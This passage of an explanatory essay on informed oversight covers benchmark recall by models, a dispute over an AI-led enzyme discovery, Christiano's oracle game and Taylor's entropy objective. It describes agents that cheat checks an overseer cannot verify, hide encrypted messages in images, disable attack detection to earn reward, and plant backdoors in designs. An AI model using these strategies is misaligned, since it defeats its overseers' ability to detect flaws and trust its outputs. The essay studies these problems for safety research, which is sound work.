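The same fault makes recall easier to spot, because a model that keeps passing tests no one could pass from the description alone must be getting the missing details elsewhere. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, that this parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

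An experienced user of that software might know the same thing from its release notes, and most employers would call that expertise. OpenAI argues that the benchmark then partly measures exposure to particular projects. Relatively little recall would distort it, because the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a gain of 30 problems out of 500.

OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many of the 500 problems each model remembered. A model that can recite a fix when questioned may also have been able to work it out without remembering it. OpenAI does report evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have already seen.

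OpenAI could easily trace the source because each problem has one known, public fix. The models could disclose at least part of what they remembered, since they recited it when GPT-5 pressed them. But the grader does not ask the model anything or read its chain of thought. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning turned up fewer and milder signs of recall. It also said it would keep investing in privately written problems. A model cannot recall a fix that did not exist when it was trained, so new problems remove the need to detect recall.

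### The enzyme dispute

In a dispute that began in September 2026, the earlier work was unpublished, so a search through published papers or public code would not have helped. On 23 September, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which said Claude had made the finding "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20.

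One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for the enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool. No one yet knows what the new system does. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), a 2021 paper on one of these viruses had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed that the row of repeats and a partner gene next to it were new discoveries.

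Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year earlier, he said, and he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the subject with Claude. He was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

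The reporters reviewed messages and other files that seemed to show Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said he had talked with Mestre about these systems for years and that many people in the field knew of them. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

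In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report from October, Mestre says that he is not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that scientific knowledge and human direction guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, which Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) carried on 16 October, he added that Claude had been able to read parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages. He still could not say whether his unpublished results had contributed to the finding.

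### How likely was the same finding without his work?

The two findings may well be the same. Mestre told Anadolu that they concern the same genes in the same viruses, and Anthropic's reply, as The Irish Times reports it, did not deny that. How strongly the match points to copying depends on how likely the agents were to find the system without his work. Suppose that, before hearing of the match, someone puts the chance that Mestre's material had reached the model at 1%, and assumes that it would then certainly have led to the same finding. If an independent search had a one in a million chance of finding the system, the match raises the probability of copying to 99.99%. If an independent search had a one in three chance, the match raises it only to about 3%:

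$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times\frac{1}{3}}\approx 3\%$$

A long passage of identical prose is like the one in a million case, because different writers rarely choose the same words. But two groups that examine the same viruses can easily find the same genes. The agents also produced 20 candidates, which gave them 20 chances to overlap with something a researcher already knew but had not published.

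Mestre doubts that agents could have found the systems so quickly, because the systems are rare and their repeats are hard to distinguish from random DNA. Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, contains evidence against the second point. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that in the session transcripts, Claude recognises the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They attribute this to signals inside Anthropic's model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. They also gave the sequences to seven of the company's models, and Infobae reports that the four most capable spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one of them spotted the repeats in only 32% of attempts.

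This makes rediscovery more believable, but only for the last part of the search, because every model in that test was already looking at the right stretch of DNA. The test does not show how likely the agents were to single it out from more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases.

Mestre was also struck that both groups had used data from the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA in a microbe infected with jumbo phages. This overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because anyone checking whether the repeats were active would look for that kind of experiment. During the week of the announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, so at least one other group was finding such arrangements without Claude.

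Mestre could recognise the overlap because he had done the earlier work. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agent searched the scientific literature after it noticed the repeats, but Claude could not have found Mestre's drafts there because they were unpublished. The transcripts show what the agents read and wrote during the 21 hours. They would not show whether the drafts had affected the model's weights during training, and if they had, Claude might have had no memory of where the idea came from. If the drafts had played no part, there was nothing to disclose. In either case, Claude could honestly have reported that it had found no earlier description.

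People outside Anthropic could assess Mestre's preferred explanation if the company released the exact prompts and the five example enzymes its scientists gave the agents. The Irish Times says the scientists did not describe the exact prompts. Only Anthropic can search the training data for Mestre's manuscript. It could also rerun the agents' search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first described the repeats to Claude. If that model found the system too, his drafts would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be hard to interpret, because an older model is also likely to be less capable.

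## The oracle game, in which a cheat passes the only test

In the cases above, nobody can say how much checking would have been enough to tell whether the output was flawed. Christiano's March 2016 post also contains a toy model in which one can count the work needed to do the task honestly, to cheat, and to catch the cheat.

### The rules and the costs

The model uses an oracle, a black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. This oracle, O, takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) and returns another string of the same length. Questions to O, called queries, count toward the resources used, but other computation does not. Both A and B can query O.

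A receives a string x of length n and outputs a string y of length 10n. The output is good if O(y) begins with x. For example, if x is 1011, a good output is any 40-bit string y for which O(y) begins with 1011.

The one exception is that A can take any string z of length 8n, append x twice, and query O on the result. The output, O(zxx), has the right length for an answer, and it passes the test because O is built so that O(O(zxx)) begins with x. But under the rules, any y of this form is worthless. Apart from this built-in regularity, O behaves as if its outputs were chosen by coin tosses.

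A random y passes with a probability of about 1 in 2^n, so an honest A that tries strings until one passes needs about 2^n queries, while a cheating A needs only one. B's test also takes one query, but to find out whether y is a cheat, B has to look for a z that gives O(zxx) = y. Since O is otherwise random, B can do no better than try the 2^(8n) possible values of z one by one.

| Task | Queries | n = 10 | n = 20 |
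|---|---|---|---|
| A finds an honest answer | about 2^n | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| A makes a cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B tests whether O(y) begins with x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B checks whether y is a cheat | up to 2^(8n) | about 10^24 | about 10^48 |

Suppose n is 10 and B can make a trillion queries, about a billion times as many as an honest A makes. B's chance of finding the right z is still less than one in a trillion. O will answer any query B makes, so no observation is closed to B. It is a logical fact that y is a cheat, and A knows it only because A started from z.

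Knowing how the cheats are made doesn't help B either. In Saunders's 2017 proposal, B remembers A's explanations so that the same trick doesn't work twice. Here B has the recipe for every cheat from the start and still cannot recognise one, so each z that A revealed would teach B about only one string.

### A rare flaw that turns up every time

With n = 10 there are 2^100 possible answers. About 2^90 of them pass the test by chance and about 2^80 pass because they are cheats, so one passing answer in 1,025 is a cheat. For any n, cheats make up about one in 2^n of the passing answers. If B drew passing answers at random and gave each full marks, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

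But A chooses which string to hand in. Suppose B gives every passing string a score of 1, and each query reduces A's payoff by c. A's payoff is then 1 − 1,024c on average if it searches honestly and 1 − c if it cheats. For any positive c, A does best to cheat, so every string B receives is a cheat. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the agent picked the flawed ones because B scored them slightly higher, but here B can score both kinds equally and still get only cheats, because they take less work.

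B cannot fix this by adjusting the score. If B knows how A chooses, B's honest estimate of U for a passing string is 0, but A has no reason to search if it always gets 0. If B knows nothing about A, B's estimate is 0.999, and A cheats.

### What z is worth

If A disclosed z, B could query O with zxx, get y back, and know that y is a cheat. That one query would replace a search of up to 10^24 queries, so B's whole difficulty is getting A to disclose z.

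Rewarding A for disclosing z fails as it did in the plagiarism example, because any reward large enough to get A to disclose z also makes cheating and confessing more rewarding than searching honestly. Christiano's separate explaining part would avoid this only if it had access to z. Otherwise it would have to do the same search as B.

Saunders applies his random checks to this game too, but here B draws a z instead of a set of books. For n = 10, B catches a cheat about once in 10^24 checks, so the fine has to exceed roughly 10^24 points, and A will never incur it during training.

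### Rewarding A for randomness

Jessica Taylor, who wrote the Arbital page as jessicat, makes a different proposal in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*. She puts part of the problem down to A having many strategies that B rates as good, among which A may choose arbitrarily. If some of them are actually bad, A may choose a bad one. She would therefore have B score A's whole distribution p over outputs, in a way that leaves only one best distribution:

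$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[B(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here p₀ is a reference distribution that the developer picks, the KL divergence measures how far p departs from it, and the constant β sets the price of departing. If p₀ gives every string the same probability, the penalty is simply the amount by which A's outputs fall short of complete randomness. A then earns more for having high entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are. The best distribution is

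$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{B(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which uses the same objective for another purpose, includes a proof that this maximum is unique. If p₀ gives every output a nonzero probability, so does p*, so some chance of a cheat remains.

In the oracle game, all passing strings have the same score, so p* gives each the same probability. With n = 10 and β = 0.05, A's answer would almost always pass and would be a cheat only about once in 1,025 times. That is about how often a random draw from the passing strings would be a cheat, which is what B needs.

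The values of J for several strategies show how much pressure the new objective puts on A. Each bit of missing entropy lowers J by about 0.035.

| What A does (n = 10, β = 0.05) | B's score | Entropy in bits | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in the same cheat every time | 1 | 0 | −2.47 |
| Cheats with a new random z each time | 1 | 80 | 0.31 |
| Searches honestly each time | 1 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Hands in random strings untested | about 0 | 100 | about 0 |

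Honest search beats cheating with a random z by only 0.35, and A has to make about 1,024 queries for every answer. If each query reduces A's payoff by more than about 0.0003, cheating is again the better strategy. For n = 20 the limit is less than a millionth, because the advantage only doubles while the search becomes about a thousand times longer.

Taylor expected the new objective to be somewhat harder to optimise than the old one, because A must be able to produce all the good answers instead of just one. She was also unsure whether one could always find a β low enough to make A do well by B's score and high enough to single out one solution. In the oracle game, a β of 0.05 works for n = 10, but with n = 30 even the best distribution would fail B's test about two thirds of the time. Lowering β to 0.01 would fix that, but for n = 10 it would shrink the advantage of honest search to 0.07.

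She still worried that a bad strategy might come close to the maximum. Christiano, commenting on her post, thought this might happen in his game. He wrote that finding the true optimum would be intractable, and that an agent that optimised imperfectly might just cheat with a random z.

### Measuring the randomness

Christiano thought that having to estimate A's entropy during training was a more fundamental difficulty. A developer could train a second model to estimate how likely A is to produce each output, but this model cannot distinguish cheats from honest answers any better than B can. Given random-looking strings that pass the test, it would estimate the cheating A's entropy at 90 bits instead of 80, and both strategies would then earn 0.65.

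B could instead look for repeated answers. An agent that cheats with random z's will repeat itself after about 1.4 trillion answers to the same x, compared with about 44 trillion for an honest agent. This test takes far fewer than 10^24 queries, but still too many to be practical.

Taylor replied that A could output its distribution one bit at a time. For each bit, A outputs a probability, the bit is drawn at random, and A receives the result before moving to the next. Multiplying the probabilities of the bits drawn gives the probability of the whole string, so a second model is unnecessary.

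This would work rather well in the oracle game. An agent that has privately chosen z already knows all 100 bits of its cheat. It has to state each bit with certainty, or the random draws will spoil the string, so it gets credit for no entropy and J falls to −2.47. An honest agent can leave the first 87 bits to chance and search only the last 13. About eight of the 8,192 possible endings pass, and A can divide its probability among the ones that do. It gets credit for almost 90 bits of entropy and makes about eight times as many queries as an ordinary search.

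The method works because A no longer chooses most of its answer. B could do much the same by tossing coins for the first 87 bits and asking A to complete the string. Taylor, writing as jessicat, had considered a similar remedy for a related puzzle, requiring A to produce its output in a provably random way, but she said it did not appear to generalise well to significantly different problems. The coin-tossing method would not work for essays, for instance, because an essay whose first nine tenths were random text would be useless.

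Language models assign a probability to each piece of text they produce. But a model that reasons before answering may settle on its answer in the reasoning, then assign a probability near 1 to the text of that answer. Both a cheat and a careful solution to a hard problem would then look predictable.

Taylor also suggested having A build its output from reversible steps, so that the entropy could be calculated without going bit by bit. Christiano objected that A could then perform only computations whose entire history can be recovered from the output, which might avoid the hard cases. Taylor proposed letting A keep some leftover bits for a penalty, but agreed that this would not work for an example based on a one-way function.

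### When flawed outputs outnumber good ones

Even with exact measurement, A produces cheats in proportion to their share of the passing strings. Christiano made that share small in his game, but he pointed out that flawed outputs can be more common than good ones. A good plan may be highly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary a lot in its other steps.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, with two workable options at each step if the plan is sound, which makes 1,024 sound plans. Suppose also that a bug in any one step relaxes the constraints on the other nine, so that each of those has four options that look fine to B. There are then 10 × 4^9, or about 2.6 million, flawed plans, and an agent that picks at random among good-looking plans will pick a flawed one more than 99.9% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Taylor agreed that a developer would also have to set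 up the problem so that the resulting distribution was desirable.

Taylor compares her method to quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best-scoring options rather than taking the best one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a guarantee for one version of it. Their agent visits every state, then settles in a random one with high observed reward. If the observed reward is wrong in at most 0.1% of states, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents that maximise reward can lose nearly 1. Cheats make up a similar share of the passing strings in the oracle game with n = 10. But the guarantee assumes that high-reward states are plentiful and that the agent can visit every state. In the game, only about one string in 1,024 passes, and trying every string would take 2^100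 queries.

Everitt and colleagues also explain that random choice helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent prefers, as the cheats are here. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing randomly would achieve nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and then asks where a trusted heap would come from.

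In current language model training, the reference distribution is usually the model before reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for the best distribution and shows that two outputs with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model cheated nine times for every honest answer, and both scored equally, the best distribution would keep that nine-to-one ratio.

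Small differences in score matter even more, because the formula turns them into exponential differences in probability. In the plagiarism example, B gave copied work 0.9 and original work 0.6. With β at 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of copying by about 400. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This method needs no β to keep the outputs varied, and it would favour a copied essay over an original one by only 3 to 2. The copied essay would still be more likely, because B's score is still the only information about quality.

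*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that draws a candidate answer from one of several models and checks how likely each model was to produce it. The algorithm tends to accept a candidate if enough of the models give it similar probabilities, and it returns no answer if it accepts none after a set number of tries.

Suppose two models search honestly in the oracle game and a third always cheats with a random z. The third is about 1,000 times as likely as either of the others to produce any given cheat. If the algorithm assumes that two of the three are safe, it accepts an honest model's candidate about 75% of the time and the cheater's about 0.3%. With up to five tries, it returns a cheat in about 0.2% of runs and no answer in about 3%.

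This calculation assumes that both honest models spread their answers evenly over the same strings, and that all three models can report the probability of any string. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would mostly return nothing. The honest models also have to run the 1,024-query search each time, so someone must already have found a way to make them do it.

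### What the game leaves out

The game does not include learning. A knows about the regularity in O from the start and cheats because it has worked out that cheating takes less effort. An agent trained by trial and error would have to find the procedure by chance, and we can't tell from the game how likely that is. In Saunders's proposed experiment with censored data, both sides would have to learn, and the overseer would learn from the right answers for half of each batch.

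Explanations are also unusually simple in this game. A single string proves that A cheated, and A necessarily had that string at the time. But a model that has learned to cut corners may have no such proof to give, and B may need to follow a long argument to see why the result is bad.

The game also doesn't require anyone to judge value. Under its rules, O(zxx) is worthless for no stated reason, and every answer has either full value or none. But someone who learns that an essay borrows its structure from an earlier one still has to decide how much that matters.

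The figure of 10^24 also depends on O being random, which rules out any shortcut. Real work has more structure, so a reviewer who knows where programmers usually make mistakes doesn't have to check every line with equal care. But an agent that has learned where reviewers look may put its flaws elsewhere.

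## Sudoku fragments, hash values and pictures with hidden messages

The oracle in Christiano's game is imaginary, but real functions can also make some outputs easy to produce and very hard to check. Two of the four examples on jessicat's page use such a function, and the other two use Sudoku and cat pictures. In each example, B is more capable than A but can't tell whether A's output has the property that makes it good.

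### Part of a Sudoku solution

A Sudoku puzzle is a grid partly filled with digits, which the solver must complete so that no digit appears twice in any row, column or box. In jessicat's example, A outputs only part of a solution, and U is high if that part belongs to some solution of the whole puzzle.

A Sudoku fragment can obey all the rules and still be impossible to complete. In a grid with four rows, four columns and the digits 1 to 4, suppose the top row begins 1, 2, 3 and the last column has a 4 further down. No digit appears twice, but nothing fits in the top right corner. A person can see this in seconds. In a very large grid, finding the contradiction might take an enormous search. The example needs large grids because a computer can solve newspaper puzzles almost instantly.

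A knows a full solution because it found one before picking out the fragment. B can check that the fragment breaks no rule, and it can solve the puzzle itself. But the puzzle may have many solutions, and most that B finds will disagree with A's fragment, which doesn't show whether the fragment is part of a valid solution.

B could also add A's digits to the clues and try to solve the puzzle again. This might sometimes work, so the example is less conclusive than the other three. But A could use the first solution it found, while B has to find one that matches the digits A has shown. When B fails, it has to give the same score to fragments that can be completed and fragments that can't. An agent that fills in a few legal digits without solving the puzzle then gets the same score as one that solves it.

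### Strings that come from a hidden x

The next two examples use a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can compute O, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its output. A string y is good if it equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x means x with three ones in front.

A picks x, computes O(111x) and hands in the result as y, so it knows that y is good. B can compute O for any input, but it can only test one guess at x at a time, and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. A good y looks to B like the result of 256 coin tosses. B therefore has to give good strings the same score as random ones, so A has no reason to produce a good one.

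jessicat sets no limit on the length of x in this example, but it needs one. O has only 2^256 possible outputs, so if x could be a thousand bits long, practically every string would equal O(111x) for some x. B could then give everything full marks. If x has to be 128 bits long, only about one string in 3 × 10^38 is good.

### Strings that must not come from a short x

The third example reverses the rule, so that y is good if it does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. A is meant to choose a string completely at random. The string might, for example, serve as a secret key. If it came from a 40-bit x, a thief who knew this could find the key by trying every possible x.

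An agent that starts from a short x knows that its string is bad. B can find this out only by trying every x, and whether that is feasible depends on the maximum length of x. The table shows how long this would take with one machine that computes O a billion times a second, and with a billion such machines.

| Length of x | Candidates | One machine | A billion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 10^12 | 18 minutes | about a microsecond |
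| 80 bits | about 10^24 | 38 million years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | about 3 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | 11 trillion years |

With 40 bits, B can check every string and give the bad ones 0, but with 128 bits there are too many to check, so it has to score all strings alike. As in the oracle game, B would then be right about almost every string drawn at random and wrong about every string from an agent that always starts from a short x.

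In the oracle game, though, cheating saved A a long search. Here, choosing a random string is about as easy as cheating, so B's score neither encourages nor discourages cheating. A might still cheat unintentionally. Computers commonly produce long "random" strings by stretching a short random seed, and an agent that did this out of habit would submit much the same kind of string that the example forbids.

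### Cat pictures

In the last example, a cat picture is good only if it contains no hidden message. Taylor and colleagues give the clearest version, with a third party, C, who would receive the message. A and B both know C's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message to C. Only C has the private key needed to read it.

Properly encrypted text looks random to anyone without the private key, and ordinary pictures also contain some random variation. A knows whether it has hidden a message. B is more intelligent than A, can examine every pixel and can encrypt its own messages, but it cannot decrypt messages meant for C, so it cannot tell whether a picture contains one.

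B therefore has to give the same score to all cat pictures that are equally good as pictures. As jessicat points out, B then either fails to reward A for clean pictures or rewards it for pictures with messages in them. Taylor and colleagues consider this example somewhat less plausible than the one about a plagiarised novel, but use it because it shows the difficulty so clearly.

B gives the same score either way, so A would need some other reason to send a message. In *Adequate oversight*, Christiano describes an outlandish case in which a hidden message could serve an outside attacker. Suppose that B gives every good cat picture 0.8, and that the attacker can reward A for a message, perhaps by interfering with A's later scores. If the reward is worth even 0.01 to A, A does better by including the message, because B has no way to penalize A for it.

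Christiano doesn't think this is likely, partly because A might never learn from a reward it had not received in training, as with Saunders's large fines. But he thinks a principled method should still exclude it. If a method is safe only because A is unlikely to think of the attack, it may stop being safe when A becomes more capable. Taylor and colleagues apply this standard to all their research topics, and regard a solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system being unable to come up with a particular strategy.

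### Proofs that an output is good or bad

In a comment under jessicat's page, Christiano divides the examples according to what A could prove to B.

| Example | What A could show B | What it would prove | Effect on A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The full solution | The output is good | Rises |
| y must equal O(111x) | x | The output is good | Rises |
| y must not equal O(111x) for a short x | x | The output is bad | Falls |
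| Cat picture without a message | The message and how A encrypted it | The output is bad | Falls |

B can check each of these proofs quickly. For a full Sudoku solution, B looks for repeated digits and compares the solution with the fragment and the original clues. For x, it computes O once. For the cat picture, it encrypts the message in the same way and looks for the result in the picture.

The two examples with O show that the difference has little to do with how hard B's calculation is. A holds the same x in both cases, and B would have to do the same search to find it. But A wants B to have x when it proves that y is good, and has every reason to withhold it when it proves that y is bad.

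B can easily handle the Sudoku fragment and the string that must equal O(111x) by giving no credit without a proof. This doesn't penalize good agents, because they always have a proof to give. The rule fails when the string must *not* come from a short x. An agent that chose its string at random has no short way to prove that no such x exists, so B would give honest agents 0 too. The same goes for an agent whose cat picture contains no hidden message.

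Most real work falls between these examples. Christiano expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides. An agent that proposes a plan might have several good reasons for it and know of two serious risks. It will readily give the reasons, so B needs a way to learn about the risks.

### Paying A to argue against its own output

The blog post *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes a way to buy evidence from someone who may present it selectively. Suppose you want the answer to a yes-or-no question, and an informant knows much more about it than you do. You can verify that each piece of evidence is real, but you can't tell what the informant has left out. So you offer to pay the informant each time you change your mind within a fixed period.

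If you currently believe yes, but all the informant's evidence together would lead you to answer no, the informant can earn one more payment by showing you the rest. So an informant who wants as much money as possible will not leave you with the wrong answer, though it may leave out evidence that would make no difference. The scheme also requires that you cannot avoid paying by pretending you never changed your mind. The post suggests committing to act on your current belief if the period ends without further evidence, or committing to bet on it.

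This would work for a single string that A had already handed in. B first believes that y is good, then A shows it x, and B changes its mind and pays. The payment has to be worth more to A than what it loses by confessing.

The scheme also avoids a problem that Taylor and colleagues raise about reports. They consider having A submit a report with each output, such as a list of the works that a story copies from, but they don't know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal plagiarism, hidden messages and offences no one had thought of. An overseer that rewards changes of mind doesn't have to name the offence in advance, because it only has to recognise the evidence when it sees it.

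Christiano, apparently commenting on this scheme, called it a nice idea but saw a problem if the payments are part of A's reward and A also chooses the output. A will then look for outputs it can reveal a lot about, as the copier did in the plagiarism example.

Rewarding A for each change in B's mind can also lead A to propose a worse plan. Suppose that A's reward is the score B gives the plan after hearing all the evidence, plus 0.1 for each change of mind (the numbers are invented). A simple, sound plan scores 0.7, and A has nothing to say that would change B's mind. A tangled plan looks good at first, but the evidence changes B's mind five times, and B's final score is 0.3. A's reward for the tangled plan is 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.8, so A proposes that one, and B is left with a bad plan even though it judges the plan accurately.

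Another version of Saunders's random checks threatens a penalty instead of offering a reward. A can submit a report with its output, and B penalizes A only if some further explanation would make the output look worse. If A confesses to a flaw, it avoids the penalty but still gets the low score that the flaw deserves, so it gains nothing by looking for flaws to confess. The weakness is again the low chance of detection, which is about 1 in 3 × 10^38 for a random guess at a 128-bit x.

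### Having another agent look for the flaw

B could also reward someone other than A for finding the flaws. In debate, each agent gains by revealing a flaw in its opponent's answer. Since an agent gets no credit for revealing flaws in its own answer, neither agent benefits from giving a very flawed one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then says that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent looks for facts that the other would rather leave out, and the judge hears only one line of argument instead of everything there is to say about both places.

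They use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to explain what the second agent adds. Training a single agent on a judge's score is like the class of problems called NP, in which someone can check a solution quickly once they have the right piece of evidence. The Sudoku fragment and the string that must equal O(111x) are of this kind. When the string must not come from a short x, B has to rule out every candidate:

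$$\text{good if some } x \text{ gives } O(111x)=y \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{good if every short } x \text{ gives } O(111x)\neq y$$

One x is enough to prove the left-hand statement or refute the right-hand one, and a second agent would have a reason to look for a refutation. With more rounds, agents can also dispute each other's objections. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with ideal play can settle a very large class of problems, even if the judge can make only quick checks.

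But their proof allows the agents unlimited computing power. A real critic that receives y would have to do the same search as B, which would take a billion machines 11 trillion years if x has 128 bits. Irving and colleagues say that debate's usefulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. The condition fails for this string, because A can cheat by computing O once. In the cat picture example, a critic without C's private key has no advantage over B.

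"AI safety via debate" also describes an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six of its pixels. When those pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the pictures when the lying program had to name its digit in advance.

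This is a good result for a judge that lacks an observation, but both programs had access to the same picture. The experiment did not test the situation in the examples with O and the cat pictures, where the liar has information that its opponent lacks.

The liar did best when it claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest program could not show one. So even an opponent that knows an answer is wrong needs some way to prove it to the judge.

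An opponent may also have no short proof to offer. Shah and colleagues describe debates in which a dishonest agent makes a long argument with a false step. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false, so it cannot show the judge the error. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far, ask it whether some claim is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. This could expose an agent that changes its story during the debate. It seems unlikely to expose an agent that hides a short x, because that agent has to tell only one lie, that it chose the string at random, and can repeat it each time it is asked.

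A critic that could read A's memory might find x there immediately, but it would need to know A's architecture, a requirement jessicat hoped to avoid.

### Making A prove that it chose at random

jessicat also considers rewarding A for generating its string in a provably random manner. If B knows that the string is random, it doesn't need an argument against it.

A simple procedure would be enough. A picks a string and sends B a fingerprint of it, computed with a one-way function, so that A can't change its choice later. B tosses a coin 256 times and sends A the results. A reveals its string, B checks it against the fingerprint, and they flip each bit of A's string where B's coin came up heads. The result is random as long as B's coin is fair, even if A started from a short x. The chance that it equals O(111x) for some 128-bit x is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

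As with the coin tosses in the oracle game, the procedure works because it takes the choice away from A. Here B could do without A and use its own 256 tosses as the string, but only because nearly every string is good. This supports jessicat's doubt that the remedy would generalise. If y must instead equal O(111x) for some 128-bit x, a random string is almost certainly bad, and random digits in a large Sudoku grid will nearly always break a rule or lead to a dead end.

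Cat pictures are a partial exception. A could choose the cat, and B could replace the random variation in the picture with its own, which would destroy any message hidden there without B having to detect it. But B has to identify which parts of the picture don't matter to the user, because randomising the rest would spoil it. A would still choose the cat, its pose and the background, and C might learn something from those choices.

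## The security plan that hides the attack

In early 2019 Christiano published a new version of his informed oversight post, with a more realistic example than hidden messages in cat pictures. A user wants an agent to protect a computer system, and gives it a high reward whenever no attack appears to have happened. The agent therefore searches for an action that will lead the user to conclude that there was no attack. It could keep attackers out, but it may be easier to undermine whatever would have alerted the user. Christiano says that an agent rewarded for acquiring resources could likewise falsely convince its user that it had acquired some.

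Suppose someone attacks the system in 30% of months (all the numbers here are invented). A's protection stops 80% of attacks, and the user's detection system notices 95% of those that succeed. A gets 1 for a month when the user notices nothing and 0 otherwise, while U is 1 for a month without a successful attack.

| What A does | Chance of a successful attack | Average reward | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
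| Nothing | 30% | 0.715 | 0.70 |
| Protects the system | 6% | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Disables detection | 30% | 1 | 0.70 |

Disabling detection raises A's reward from 0.943 to 1, although attacks succeed five times as often. Better protection can raise the reward to 1 at most, so it never beats sabotage. A better detection system doesn't help either, because even if it detected every successful attack, protection would earn 0.94 and sabotage would still earn 1.

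As long as A leaves the detection system alone, the average reward and the average U differ by at most 0.015. A developer who checked the reward against ordinary behaviour would find it very accurate. But the user relies on an instrument that A can affect, as with the camera in the vault.

### Watching every bit

B could record everything A sends to the rest of the system instead of waiting for an alarm. Christiano answers that seeing bits cross an interface gives B almost no information, because something that looks innocuous can cause a great deal of trouble. Even a mundane gap in B's understanding could hide an attack as effectively as being unable to observe A at all.

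In the terms used earlier, B has the observation but lacks the logical fact of what those bits will do when they arrive. Recording more data would not reveal it.

Christiano gives a related example in the discussion under *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), a post from the same series. An agent, A, proposes a computer design that contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take over the computer. B has the complete design and can study it before anyone builds the machine, and A has not tampered with any instrument. If A chose the design for its backdoor, A could quickly show B the flaw. But A has no reason to reveal it, because it would prove that the output is bad, like the short x behind a supposedly random string.

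### Rejecting what B does not understand

Wei Dai had seen little at stake in whether an AI system can make original art, and he found the security example more motivating. But he still did not see why there was a problem, and he proposed several simple remedies in a long forum exchange with Christiano.

One was for B to give a low rating to any action whose rationale it cannot understand. A could then do no better than B, but Dai thought this acceptable because Christiano's plan trains a series of increasingly strong agents, each with a stronger overseer. Later agents could do what A was not allowed to do, once their overseers understood it.

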